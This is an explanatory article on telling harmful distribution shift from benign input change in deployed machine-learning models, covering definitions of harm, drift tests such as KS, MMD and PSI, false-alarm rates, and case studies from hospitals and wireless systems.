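# Distinguishing harmful distribution shift from benign input change

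## What makes a change in the data harmful to a model?

A machine-learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on another. The data can change between the two as patients get older, a laboratory buys new equipment or a disease spreads. Researchers call this change "distribution shift", "dataset shift" or "drift". Some shifts make a model's predictions worse, many make no real difference, and a few make the predictions better. An operator needs to know which kind has occurred, because retraining a model or taking it out of service is expensive. However, the true outcomes needed to check the predictions often arrive late or never.

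In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to build a classifier that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 inputs are mostly laboratory tests, imaging reports and administrative data. Anyone running such a model has to wait at least two weeks, or longer if records arrive late, to learn whether today's predictions were right.

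The inputs change in the meantime. In the Toronto records, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and the team's drift detector found no shift. When another hospital changed how many blood tests it ran for heart failure (BNP) and clotting (D-dimer), the detector did find shifts, and the model got worse for several groups of patients. On the day of such a change, the operator sees only the inputs. They need a definition of harm to choose sensibly between carrying on, asking doctors to check a sample of cases, retraining the model and switching it off.

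### Distributions, risk and the types of shift

The source distribution is the distribution of inputs and outcomes on which the developers trained and validated the model. The target distribution is the distribution of inputs and outcomes where the model is used. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the true outcome. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the model's expected loss on a distribution, written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, X the input, Y the outcome and ℓ the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. People can't observe risk directly, so they estimate it from labeled cases, whose true outcomes they know.

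Researchers usually sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give a clinical example of each type:

- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of outcome to input stays fixed. A hospital trains a model on elderly patients and uses it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic.
- **Label shift:** the frequency of outcomes changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay fixed. An outbreak makes a disease far more common, but it looks the same in each patient.
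- **Concept shift:** the relation of outcome to input changes, whether or not the inputs do. New clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out that a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes both changes together.

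Knowing the type of shift does not tell you whether it is harmful either, as one of their simulations shows. Two classes of points form round, overlapping clouds whose centers lie two units apart. In the source data, class 1 makes up 25% of cases, and the model applies the best possible rule for that mix. Their formula gives error rates of about 33% on class 1 and 6% on class 0, for an overall risk of about 13%. Label shift changes only the weights of those two error rates, not the rates themselves. If class 1 falls to 10% of cases, the risk drops to about 9%. If it rises to 75%, the risk doubles to about 26%. When the centers are four units apart, the classes barely overlap, and a large label shift, from 70% class 1 to 30%, raises the error from roughly 2% to roughly 3%, an increase most operators would ignore.

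### Harm as a rise in risk beyond a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore define harm by its effect on the model. A shift is harmful when

target risk > source risk + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the largest rise in risk that the operator accepts without an alarm. Every other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk. In the simulation with overlapping clouds they set the tolerance at five percentage points, and the shift becomes harmful once class 1 passes about 44% of cases.

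The tolerance can also be relative. A model with a 2% error rate and a relative tolerance of one half may go up to 3%, whereas an absolute tolerance of five points would let it reach 7%. Alternatively, the operator can ignore the source risk and raise an alarm whenever accuracy drops below a fixed floor, such as 80%. For data that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the target risk with the running risk, the expected loss averaged over all cases since monitoring began, and track it with a sequential test. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They say an alarm may lead the operator to stop the deployment and start retraining or fine-tuning.

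### What an ordinary drift test checks

Most drift monitoring tests a different hypothesis, that source inputs and recent inputs come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis). The operator runs a two-sample test, which computes some measure of the difference between a sample of each. Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little by chance, so the test also computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two distributions were identical. When the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm. A small p-value is evidence that the distribution changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change or the probability that the change has harmed the model.

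The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the change it looks for is present. Power depends heavily on the amount of data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ran a common drift test on tissue images from a hospital outside the training set. The test detected the shift 16% of the time with 10 images, 38% with 20, and 87% with 50, so getting no alarm from a test on ten cases is very weak evidence that the data hasn't shifted.

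"False alarm" means something different under each of the two null hypotheses. For an operator who cares about harm, it is an alarm raised when no harmful shift has occurred, whereas for an ordinary drift test it is an alarm raised when there was no shift at all. If the inputs change but the error rate does not, an alarm is correct under the drift test's null hypothesis but false for the operator. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the practical result as unnecessary retraining.

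The word "shift" needs some care here as well. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Under that meaning, no shift implies no harm, since the same distribution gives the same risk. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* defines data drift as a change in the inputs only, which is the part an operator can see without labels. On that narrower meaning all four combinations can happen:

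| | Risk rises beyond the tolerance | Risk stays within the tolerance or falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change** | Harmful shift. An input test with enough data raises an alarm, and the operator needs it. | Benign shift. The same test raises the same alarm, and the operator does not need it. |
| **Inputs stay the same** | Harmful concept shift. An input test has nothing to detect. | Normal operation, or a change in outcomes too small to matter. An input test fires only by chance. |

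Within the same prediction task, one change in the data can harm a model's performance while another does little or no harm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports both results for predicting death within 14 days from hospital records. Models trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no performance when tested on each half-year that followed. Performance clearly fell when the training data covered only adults aged 18 to 52 and the test data included more and more patients outside that range.

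A benign shift can set off most detectors. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 14 shifts, using models that classify rows of a table. In one shift, where the task was to predict income from census data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on the new data, yet 12 of the 15 existing label-free detectors raised an alarm essentially every time.

### The same shift can be benign for one model and harmful for another

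Harm in this sense belongs to a shift and a model together. Ginsberg and colleagues trained two models to diagnose heart disease on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested them on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. A model built from decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70. A small neural network, which had started at 0.85, fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. An operator willing to lose 0.2 would call the shift benign for the first model and harmful for the second. (Few hospitals ought to be that willing.)

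Training also determines which changes a model can handle. In another experiment, Ginsberg and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tried from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles not in the training data. Human intuition doesn't reliably predict which changes will be harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a classifier trained on clean digits and tested it on several kinds of corrupted image, with the tolerance set at ten points. Only translation consistently did harm, though it is arguably the mildest of these corruptions to the human eye.

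Even the form of a model's output affects how harmful a shift is. Podkopaev and Ramdas also studied a system that returns a list of candidate labels for each photograph and incurs a loss only when the true label is missing from the list. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. When they set the system to produce longer lists, fog did less damage.

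Whether a change counts as harmful can depend on the choice of loss, even for the same model and data. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models went on ranking patients by risk about as well as before, so an operator watching the ranking would have seen nothing wrong. But their calibration got worse, so the probabilities they gave no longer matched how often the injury occurred. A doctor who treated every patient above a stated risk would have treated the wrong number of people. A hospital that fears missed cases more than needless treatment can also weight missed cases more heavily in the loss, which again changes which shifts count as harmful.

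An average can also hide harm to a subgroup. In the Toronto study, the change in BNP testing lowered the AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. That is a severe loss for this group, but if the group is small, average performance over all patients may stay within the set tolerance.

The choice of tolerance can determine whether a shift counts as harmful. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 points, which makes seven of their 14 shifts harmful and seven benign. They get this threshold by applying Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, to 1,280 cases. It therefore reflects how small a drop the sample could reliably reveal, not how much harm wrong predictions do. The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many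 cases would reduce it to 2.4 points. Four of the seven "benign" shifts, with drops of 2.8, 3.1, 4.4 and 4.5 points, would then count as harmful, although neither the models nor the data had changed.

### Definitions of harm differ between studies

A shift can be defined as harmful without a measured rise in error. Ginsberg and colleagues, who introduced a detection method called the Detectron, define harmful covariate shift as a change that "may weaken" a model's generalization. Under their formal definition, which doesn't require outcomes from the target data, a shift is harmful if there are two or more models that all do well on source data but are more likely to disagree with one another on target data than on source data.

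The Detectron definition describes the risk of damage more than damage itself. If two good models disagree on the new patients, at least one of them must be wrong somewhere, but it may not be the one the hospital uses. Such a shift would be harmful under the Detectron definition but could be benign under Podkopaev and Ramdas's. Ginsberg and colleagues separately used labels to confirm the damage on their benchmarks. Accuracy on the tissue images, for example, fell from 93% to 81%.

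Later work mostly ties harm to performance, with varying precision. Subasri and colleagues call a detected shift harmful when it comes with reduced performance, but they don't specify a tolerance. In their 2025 hospital study, Nguyen and colleagues say a monitor should raise an alarm only if the inputs differ and the model underperforms. For monitoring with labels, Guan and colleagues place the cutoff at a baseline score minus a set threshold, which is close to the definition by risk and tolerance.

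A study may also test a hypothesis that doesn't match its definition of harm. The Detectron experiments tested whether the two distributions were identical. The monitor in *When to Trust a PFN* tests the same thing, even though its evaluation sorts shifts by measured accuracy. In both cases, the limit on false alarms is guaranteed only when there is no shift at all, so an operator cannot rely on it under a benign shift. The tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Zhang and colleagues do limit false alarms under benign shift, but they need some true outcomes from the target.

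## Why can inputs change significantly while accuracy stays the same?

A model's overall error rate is an average of its error rates on different kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is. When the inputs shift, the weights change, but the overall error rate rises only if the kinds of input the model handles badly become more common.

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 20% to group B. Then a nearby clinic closes, and the shares swap to 20% and 80%. Nothing changes within either group, so this is a covariate shift. Its effect on three possible models is as follows:

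| | Error on A | Error on B | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | none |
| **Model 2** | 5% | 45% | 13% | 37% | +24 points |
| **Model 3** | 45% | 5% | 37% | 13% | −24 points |

The patients are the same in every row, so a two-sample test on the inputs gives the same result for all three models. The overall validation score doesn't help much either, since models 1 and 2 both start at 13%. The hospital has to look at the error in each group to tell the models apart.

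### The change in risk is a covariance

The same reasoning works for any covariate shift. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the source and q(x) their density in the target. Let m(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, which for a classifier is the probability of a mistake. Under covariate shift, m(x) is the same in source and target because neither the model nor the relationship between input and outcome has changed. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how common an input is in the target relative to the source. In the example, it is 0.25 for group A and 4 for group B.

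1. Averaging over the target is the same as averaging over the source with each case weighted by w, so target risk = E_p[w(X) m(X)], where E_p is the average over the source.
2. Subtracting the source risk gives change in risk = E_p[(w(X) − 1) m(X)].
3. The average of w over the source is exactly 1, because the target probabilities add up to 1. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so

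change in risk = Cov_p(w(X), m(X)).

For model 2 this gives 0.8 × (−0.75) × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.45 = 0.24, the 24 points in the table.

The first step is importance weighting, a standard tool that lets an operator estimate the target risk from source labels alone, provided that the shift is a covariate shift and the operator knows the density ratio. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the tool to Shimodaira (2000), and *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) proves that it is valid for any loss function.

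A covariance is also the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. For model 2, the standard deviation is 1.5 for w and 0.16 for m, and the correlation is 1. For model 1, w has the same standard deviation but m doesn't vary, and for model 3 the correlation is −1. A test on inputs responds only to differences between p and q, which determine w. It doesn't measure m, so it can't show whether the product is large, zero or negative.

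In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues prove a related identity that doesn't require covariate shift. They use the joint density ratio of inputs and outcomes with the 0-or-1 loss, so every case the model gets right contributes zero. Accuracy therefore changes only if mistakes become more or less common. An accurate model's mistakes are a small part of the data, and a shift can rearrange the rest without changing the accuracy.

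In their benchmark, a standard drift measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), raised an alarm essentially every time on a shift in hospital readmission data that improved accuracy by 2.3 points. It did the same on a shift in forest survey data that reduced accuracy by 83.5 points.

### How large the change can be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of inputs. In the example it is 0.6, because group B goes from 20% to 80%. It also equals half the source average of |w − 1|, which leads to a bound. Since w − 1 averages to zero, subtracting a constant from m leaves the covariance unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values of m, what remains is never larger than half the range. Therefore

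|change in risk| ≤ (highest m − lowest m) × total variation distance.

For models 2 and 3, the bound is 0.40 × 0.6, or 24 points, which equals the actual change in their accuracy. For model 1, it is zero. Someone who knows nothing about the model has to assume a range of 1, which raises the bound to 60 points in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues derive a looser bound of twice the total variation distance, which would be 120 points here, because they don't use the fact that cases added in one place have to come from another.

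In principle, an operator could use the bound to dismiss small shifts. With a tolerance of five points and a range of 0.40, any covariate shift with a distance below 0.125 is benign. However, the range has to cover every input, and most models have some inputs they nearly always get wrong. The distance is also hard to estimate for images or long patient records. The bound is more useful for explaining why a shift can be harmless than for proving that a particular shift is.

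Both results assume that every target input could also have occurred in the source. If a hospital trains a model only on adults aged 18 to 52, a 70-year-old has a source density of zero and the ratio is undefined. Let a be the share of target cases that fall outside the source in this way. With w set from the remaining cases, the change in risk becomes

Cov_p(w(X), m(X)) + a × (average loss on the new inputs − source risk).

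Source data contain no direct evidence about the average loss on the new inputs. If the source error is 13% and 10% of the target inputs are new, the second term could be between −1.3 and +8.7 percentage points. Narrowing this range requires either labels or an assumption about how the model extrapolates.

Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. If a group makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target, its density ratio is 50. About ten of 1,000 validation patients then determine half of the reweighted estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly.

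### Why many shifts turn out to be benign

The covariance is zero when the feature that shifts is unrelated to the model's errors. If a hospital renumbers its wards, an input column changes, but the error stays the same as long as the ward number affects neither the prediction nor the outcome. A shift in a feature the model doesn't use can still raise its error. If a model doesn't use smoking status and makes more mistakes on smokers, its error will rise when the share of smokers grows.

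Nguyen and colleagues built a simple example of this with two classes of points in a plane. When they moved the points parallel to the boundary between the classes, the inputs changed but the accuracy did not. They had designed their monitor not to raise alarms on benign shifts. It raised none when the points moved 0.7 standard deviations, but it did at 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations.

Some models have learned to give the same answer across a range of inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, then tested it on photographs of the same objects at angles from 180 to 355. Their drift tests clearly detected the shift, but it did not harm the classifier's accuracy. Assuming such an invariance without testing it would be risky, because Podkopaev and Ramdas found that simple translation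 of digits was consistently harmful.

Label shift can help a model too. With two classes, the change in error is the change in the share of class 1 multiplied by the gap between the error rates on class 1 and class 0. If the harder class becomes rarer, the error falls, as in the simulation with overlapping clouds. Nguyen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the rise in accuracy on the census data. The shifted data described women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so a prediction of "low income" was right more often. (The other inputs changed as well, so this wasn't a pure label shift.)

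Finally, inputs can move away from the decision boundary, the line where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. A model's errors are usually cases near this line. If a new scanner makes tumors look more distinct in its images, the inputs have shifted and the task has become easier.

### Two hospitals with new scanners, one failure

Something like this appears to have happened in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026), a study of cancer detection. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It classifies a small image of tissue by comparing it with two sentences, one describing a tumor and one describing normal tissue. They left the model unchanged throughout and tested it on images from five hospitals that were not used in its training.

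Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their 33,560 images served as the reference. The other two, Site 4 and Site 5, each used a different scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two sites, with tumors in half the images, so the frequency of tumors could not explain any difference. They measured the shift in four ways and divided each score by the score of ordinary batches from the reference hospitals.

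| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **MMD and Wasserstein distance** | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| **Change in AUROC** | about −0.25 | about +0.03 to +0.05 |

The fourth measure, the score of a simple classifier trained to tell the new images from the reference images, roughly doubled at both hospitals. All four measures would have triggered an alarm at both, and the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better.

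The model's outputs explain the difference. At Site 4, its tumor probabilities clustered around 50% for both healthy and cancerous tissue, while at Site 5 the probabilities for the two tissue types stayed well apart. Guan and Zhou measured the model's confidence without labels by averaging the distance of its predictions from 50% and scaling the result to run from 0 to 1. This score fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at Site 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at Site 5.

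The result is good evidence that a large shift need not be harmful, but much weaker evidence that confidence reliably tracks harm, because it covers only two shifts. The 20 batches from each site overlap heavily, so their agreement mainly rules out sampling noise. A model can also be confidently wrong, or right but unsure. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, a detector based on the model's highest class probability caught six of the seven harmful shifts at least 96% of the time, but it was also one of the detectors that raised false alarms on the census data.

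### An early attempt to judge harm after detecting a shift

Rabanser and colleagues had already tried to separate the two questions in *Failing Loudly*. They first ran a drift test. If it found a shift, they used a second procedure to judge whether the shift was "malignant", meaning that it damaged the model's predictions:

1. Train a domain classifier, a model that predicts whether a case comes from the source or the target, on half of the data.
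2. Apply it to the other half and pick out the cases it most confidently assigns to the target.
3. Obtain the true labels of those cases and compare the original model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source data.
4. Call the shift harmful if accuracy has dropped by more than a threshold the user chooses.

The procedure classed a mixture of rotation, translation and zoom applied to handwritten digits as harmful. It classed the shift between the training and test sets of the original digit dataset as harmless. That split was supposedly random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. A test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

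Rabanser and colleagues call their method a heuristic and acknowledge that access to true labels is a strong assumption, though they report needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there are cases in the sample. How the method chooses cases to label is a more serious weakness. A good domain classifier in effect learns the density ratio w, so the method measures the model's error where w is highest, but the covariance also depends on how many cases fall in that region.

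In the two-group example, the most target-like patients all come from group B. Labeling them would give an error estimate of 45% for model 2, when its true target error is 37%. If the shares move only from 80/20 to 78/22, the domain classifier still picks patients from group B, given enough data. The estimate is still 45%, but the true error has risen only from 13% to 13.8%. The method is good at finding cases that deserve a closer look, but labeling a random sample of target patients would give the hospital an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

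### Monitoring estimated error instead of drift

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) compared drift detectors with a monitor that estimates error. The monitored model, meant for mobile base stations, estimates how buildings and movement distort a radio signal so that the receiver can correct for it. It works from pilots, which are signals that a phone transmits and whose content the base station already knows.

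To monitor the model, the team hid six of the 24 groups of pilots in each time slot. The model estimated the distortion at the hidden pilots from the other 18 groups, and the monitor compared these estimates with the signals received there. Subtracting the expected noise from the average squared difference gives an estimate of the model's error.

The researchers simulated ten radio environments at 13 noise levels. They calibrated three monitors to raise alarms in 5% of time windows in one baseline environment. They classed a window as harmful if the model's mean squared error was at least 1.5 times the baseline at the same noise level, and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times the baseline.

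| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated error on hidden pilots** | 82% | 9% |
| **Drift in the model's internal activations** | 58% | 34% |
| **Drift in the inputs** | 38% | 31% |

The input detector was therefore almost as likely to raise an alarm in a benign window as in a harmful one. It flagged 43% of windows in an environment where the model did better than at baseline, but only 13% in one where long echoes had severely degraded the model's performance. The activation detector flagged 59% of windows in an environment the model had never seen, although the model's error there was within 10% of the baseline. Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor, which then flagged 96% of harmful windows and 8% of benign ones. But averaging also raised the benign alarm rates of the activation and input detectors to 60% and 53%, because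 more data make any difference easier to detect, harmful or not.

These alarm rates come from one simulation run and exclude the borderline windows between 1.2 and 1.5. The pilots also give the monitor something close to true labels. A hospital has no equivalent, because it can't insert a few cases with known outcomes among today's patients.

Even an accurate estimate of error is useful only if it measures the right loss. Darabi and colleagues also used the monitor to switch between their model and a conventional method, choosing whichever had the lower estimated squared error. In one test with abrupt changes of environment, switching gave a lower squared error than the conventional method alone. But the receiver failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% for the conventional method, because the model's remaining errors did more damage to decoding.

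## Why do drift alarms multiply on large data streams, and what do they still miss?

A drift test's power grows with the amount of data, so a test on a large data stream will detect almost any difference between source inputs and recent ones. Some difference nearly always exists. Dette, Möllenhoff and Wied (2025), in *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions*, quote John Tukey's 1991 remark that the effects of two treatments are "always different - in some decimal place". The same is true of the patients a hospital sees in two months. When a test on a million patients rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, the rejection is almost certainly correct, but the hospital learns very little from it.

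### How small a shift the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature, such as blood pressure, in two samples. For each possible value, it takes the share of cases at or below that value in each sample. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n cases in each sample, the test rejects at the 5% level when

D > 1.358 × √(2/n).

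To express this distance as a shift in the mean, suppose the feature is normally distributed and only its mean moves, by δ standard deviations. The largest gap is then 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, or about 0.4δ for small shifts. The last column below assumes that blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg.

| Cases in each sample | Critical distance | Shift in the mean | Shift in blood pressure |
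|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0.061 | 0.15 standard deviations | 3 mmHg |
| **10,000** | 0.019 | 0.05 standard deviations | 1 mmHg |
| **1,000,000** | 0.0019 | 0.005 standard deviations | 0.1 mmHg |

A doctor would ignore a change of 0.1 mmHg, and few models would make noticeably more mistakes because of it. The p-value doesn't help distinguish such a change from a serious one. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the evidence for a shift grows with the sample size even when the shift is negligible.

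Ba also advises that when a test raises no alarm, the operator should calculate its power to detect the smallest shift that matters in practice. If the power is below 80%, the lack of an alarm is uninformative.

### A harmful shift that the same test misses

Suppose a rare subgroup grows from 1% to 5% of a hospital's patients. The model errs on 45% of this subgroup and on 5% of everyone else. Its total error rises from 5.4% (0.01 × 45% + 0.99 × 5%) to 7.0% (0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 5%). The model makes about 30% more mistakes, and the shift is harmful if the tolerance is a rise of one percentage point in total error.

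Only 4% of the patients have moved from one group to the other, so the cumulative distribution of any single feature can shift by at most 0.04. A KS test with 1,000 cases in each sample needs a gap of 0.061, so it will usually raise no alarm. Even if one feature separated the subgroup perfectly, the hospital would need about 2,300 cases in each sample to lower that threshold to 0.04. If the subgroup's values are only half a standard deviation higher on average, the largest gap is about 0.008, and the hospital needs about 59,000 cases in each sample.

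Detection is much easier if the hospital already knows which subgroup to watch. The subgroup grows from about 10 patients in 1,000 to about 50, and a simple comparison of the two proportions would detect that almost every time.

Experiments also show that drift detectors can miss changes confined to a small part of the data. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024), common detectors found noise in a subgroup only when the subgroup made up a large share of the data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats the noise experiments from *Failing Loudly*, with a separate KS test on each dimension of the input. When all the inputs were noisy, the median p-value fell below the threshold at 50 cases. When half were noisy it took 200 cases, and when a tenth were noisy it took 10,000. The MMD drift measure, tested on up to 1,000 cases, did not detect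 the noise when it affected only a tenth of the inputs.

DriftInspector, the method in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), tests many subgroups separately and does better than other detectors on small ones. But it can also flag tiny differences as highly significant. One flagged subgroup had a divergence of only −0.62% and a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) of 39.8.

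Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of the patients take drug A and the other half take drug B. Later, half take both drugs and the rest take neither. Each drug's share is still 50%, so a test on either feature has nothing to detect, even though the model was never trained on a patient who takes both.

### More features and more days mean more alarms

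Most models have many features, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each of K independent tests has a 5% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^K. That is 51% for 14 features and 99% for the 91 inputs of the Toronto mortality model. A hospital that tested all 91 every day could expect four or five false alarms a day, and more than 130 a month.

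Repeating the tests over time has a similar effect. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, calculate that 81 independent tests at the 5% level have a 98.4% chance of at least one false alarm when there is no shift. If each test reuses the earlier data and adds one new case, the chance is about 23%, still far above 5%.

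The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Ba prefers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 5% × k/K, and raises an alarm for the features with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of alarms that are false to 5%, where "false" again means that the feature has not shifted at all.

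Neither correction prevents alarms on trivial shifts. With 91 features, the Bonferroni correction raises the KS test's critical distance by about half. At 1,000 cases the distance rises from 0.061 to 0.091, which makes the growing subgroup even harder to detect. At a million cases it rises from 0.0019 to 0.0029, so the test still flags a shift of 0.007 standard deviations.

### Five detectors over 30 days

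Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Using about 30,000 census records with 14 features, Singh drew a random batch for each of 30 days, compared each batch with a fixed reference set, and repeated this five times for each batch size from 50 to 500.

The detectors were the KS test, MMD, the least-squares density difference (LSDD, an estimate of the squared difference between two densities), adversarial validation and the Population Stability Index (PSI). Adversarial validation raises an alarm if a domain classifier separates new records from reference records with an AUROC of at least 0.6. The PSI compares histograms, and Singh set its threshold at 0.2. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, and counted the days on which each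 detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Alarm days out of 30 with no shift, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PSI** | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| **KS** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| **LSDD** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| **MMD** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
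| **Adversarial validation** | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 records, although nothing had changed. It raised none with batches of 300 or more. MMD raised no false alarms at any batch size, but with its default settings it missed a 20-year increase in age.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms at the cost of sensitivity. The published numbers don't support this. The alarm counts with and without the correction are identical for every detector and batch size, and the results on sensitivity cover only the uncorrected versions. Fourteen independent KS tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, not 0.4, so the software may have corrected for multiple tests in both versions. (Singh also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, when 0.05/14 is 0.0036.)

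Correcting for 14 features makes the KS test less sensitive to a shift in any one of them. For a batch of 200 and a very large reference set, the calculated critical distance rises from 0.096 to 0.126, so the mean of a normal feature has to move by 0.32 standard deviations to reach it, instead of 0.24. MMD and LSDD compare all the features at once, so they need no correction for the number of features.

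Singh measured whether the detectors flagged the shift in age, but not whether that shift would have made an income model worse.

### Raising alarms only for large shifts

If an operator stops testing inputs, a laboratory might start reporting results in different units without anyone noticing. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a paper from Google, argue that errors in the input data can cancel out any gains in a model's speed and accuracy. Checks for such errors also need to be precise, meaning a high share of their alarms should be correct. In a case study at a large technology company, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, improved average precision 2.1-fold over an earlier method.

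Data errors of this kind often cause large shifts, so one remedy is to set a threshold on the size of the shift. The PSI, which is popular in credit scoring, works this way. It divides a feature into bins and compares the share of source cases in each bin, p, with the share of recent cases, q:

PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p).

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a significant change that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cutoff at 0.2. For a normal feature whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, the PSI is about δ², so a cutoff of 0.10 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.32 standard deviations. A shift of 0.005 standard deviations would give a PSI of about 0.000025, far below the cutoff, even with a million cases.

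On small samples, however, the PSI is mostly noise. If nothing has changed, its average value is about (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With Singh's ten bins, batches of 50 and a large reference set, that average is 0.18, just under the alarm threshold of 0.2. Each feature has about a one in three chance of crossing the threshold, so 14 features should trigger an alarm nearly every day.

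With batches of 100, the same theory predicts alarms on only about seven days out of 30, but Singh found them on 29. Rare categories are a likely reason for the gap. If a small batch contains no cases from a bin, the PSI is undefined, and the software has to merge bins or fill in a number. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also notes that a single rare bin can dominate the PSI and set off a false alarm.

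Ba therefore replaces the fixed cutoffs with ones that depend on sample size, building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. For ten bins and a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, the threshold is 0.338 for two samples of 100, 0.169 for two of 200 and 0.034 for two of 1,000. This fixes the problem with small batches but brings back the one with large streams. For two samples of a million, the threshold is about 0.00003, and the PSI has become an ordinary significance test. Ba recommends always reporting the estimated size of a shift, with a confidence interval, alongside the p-value, but the operator still has to decide what size matters.

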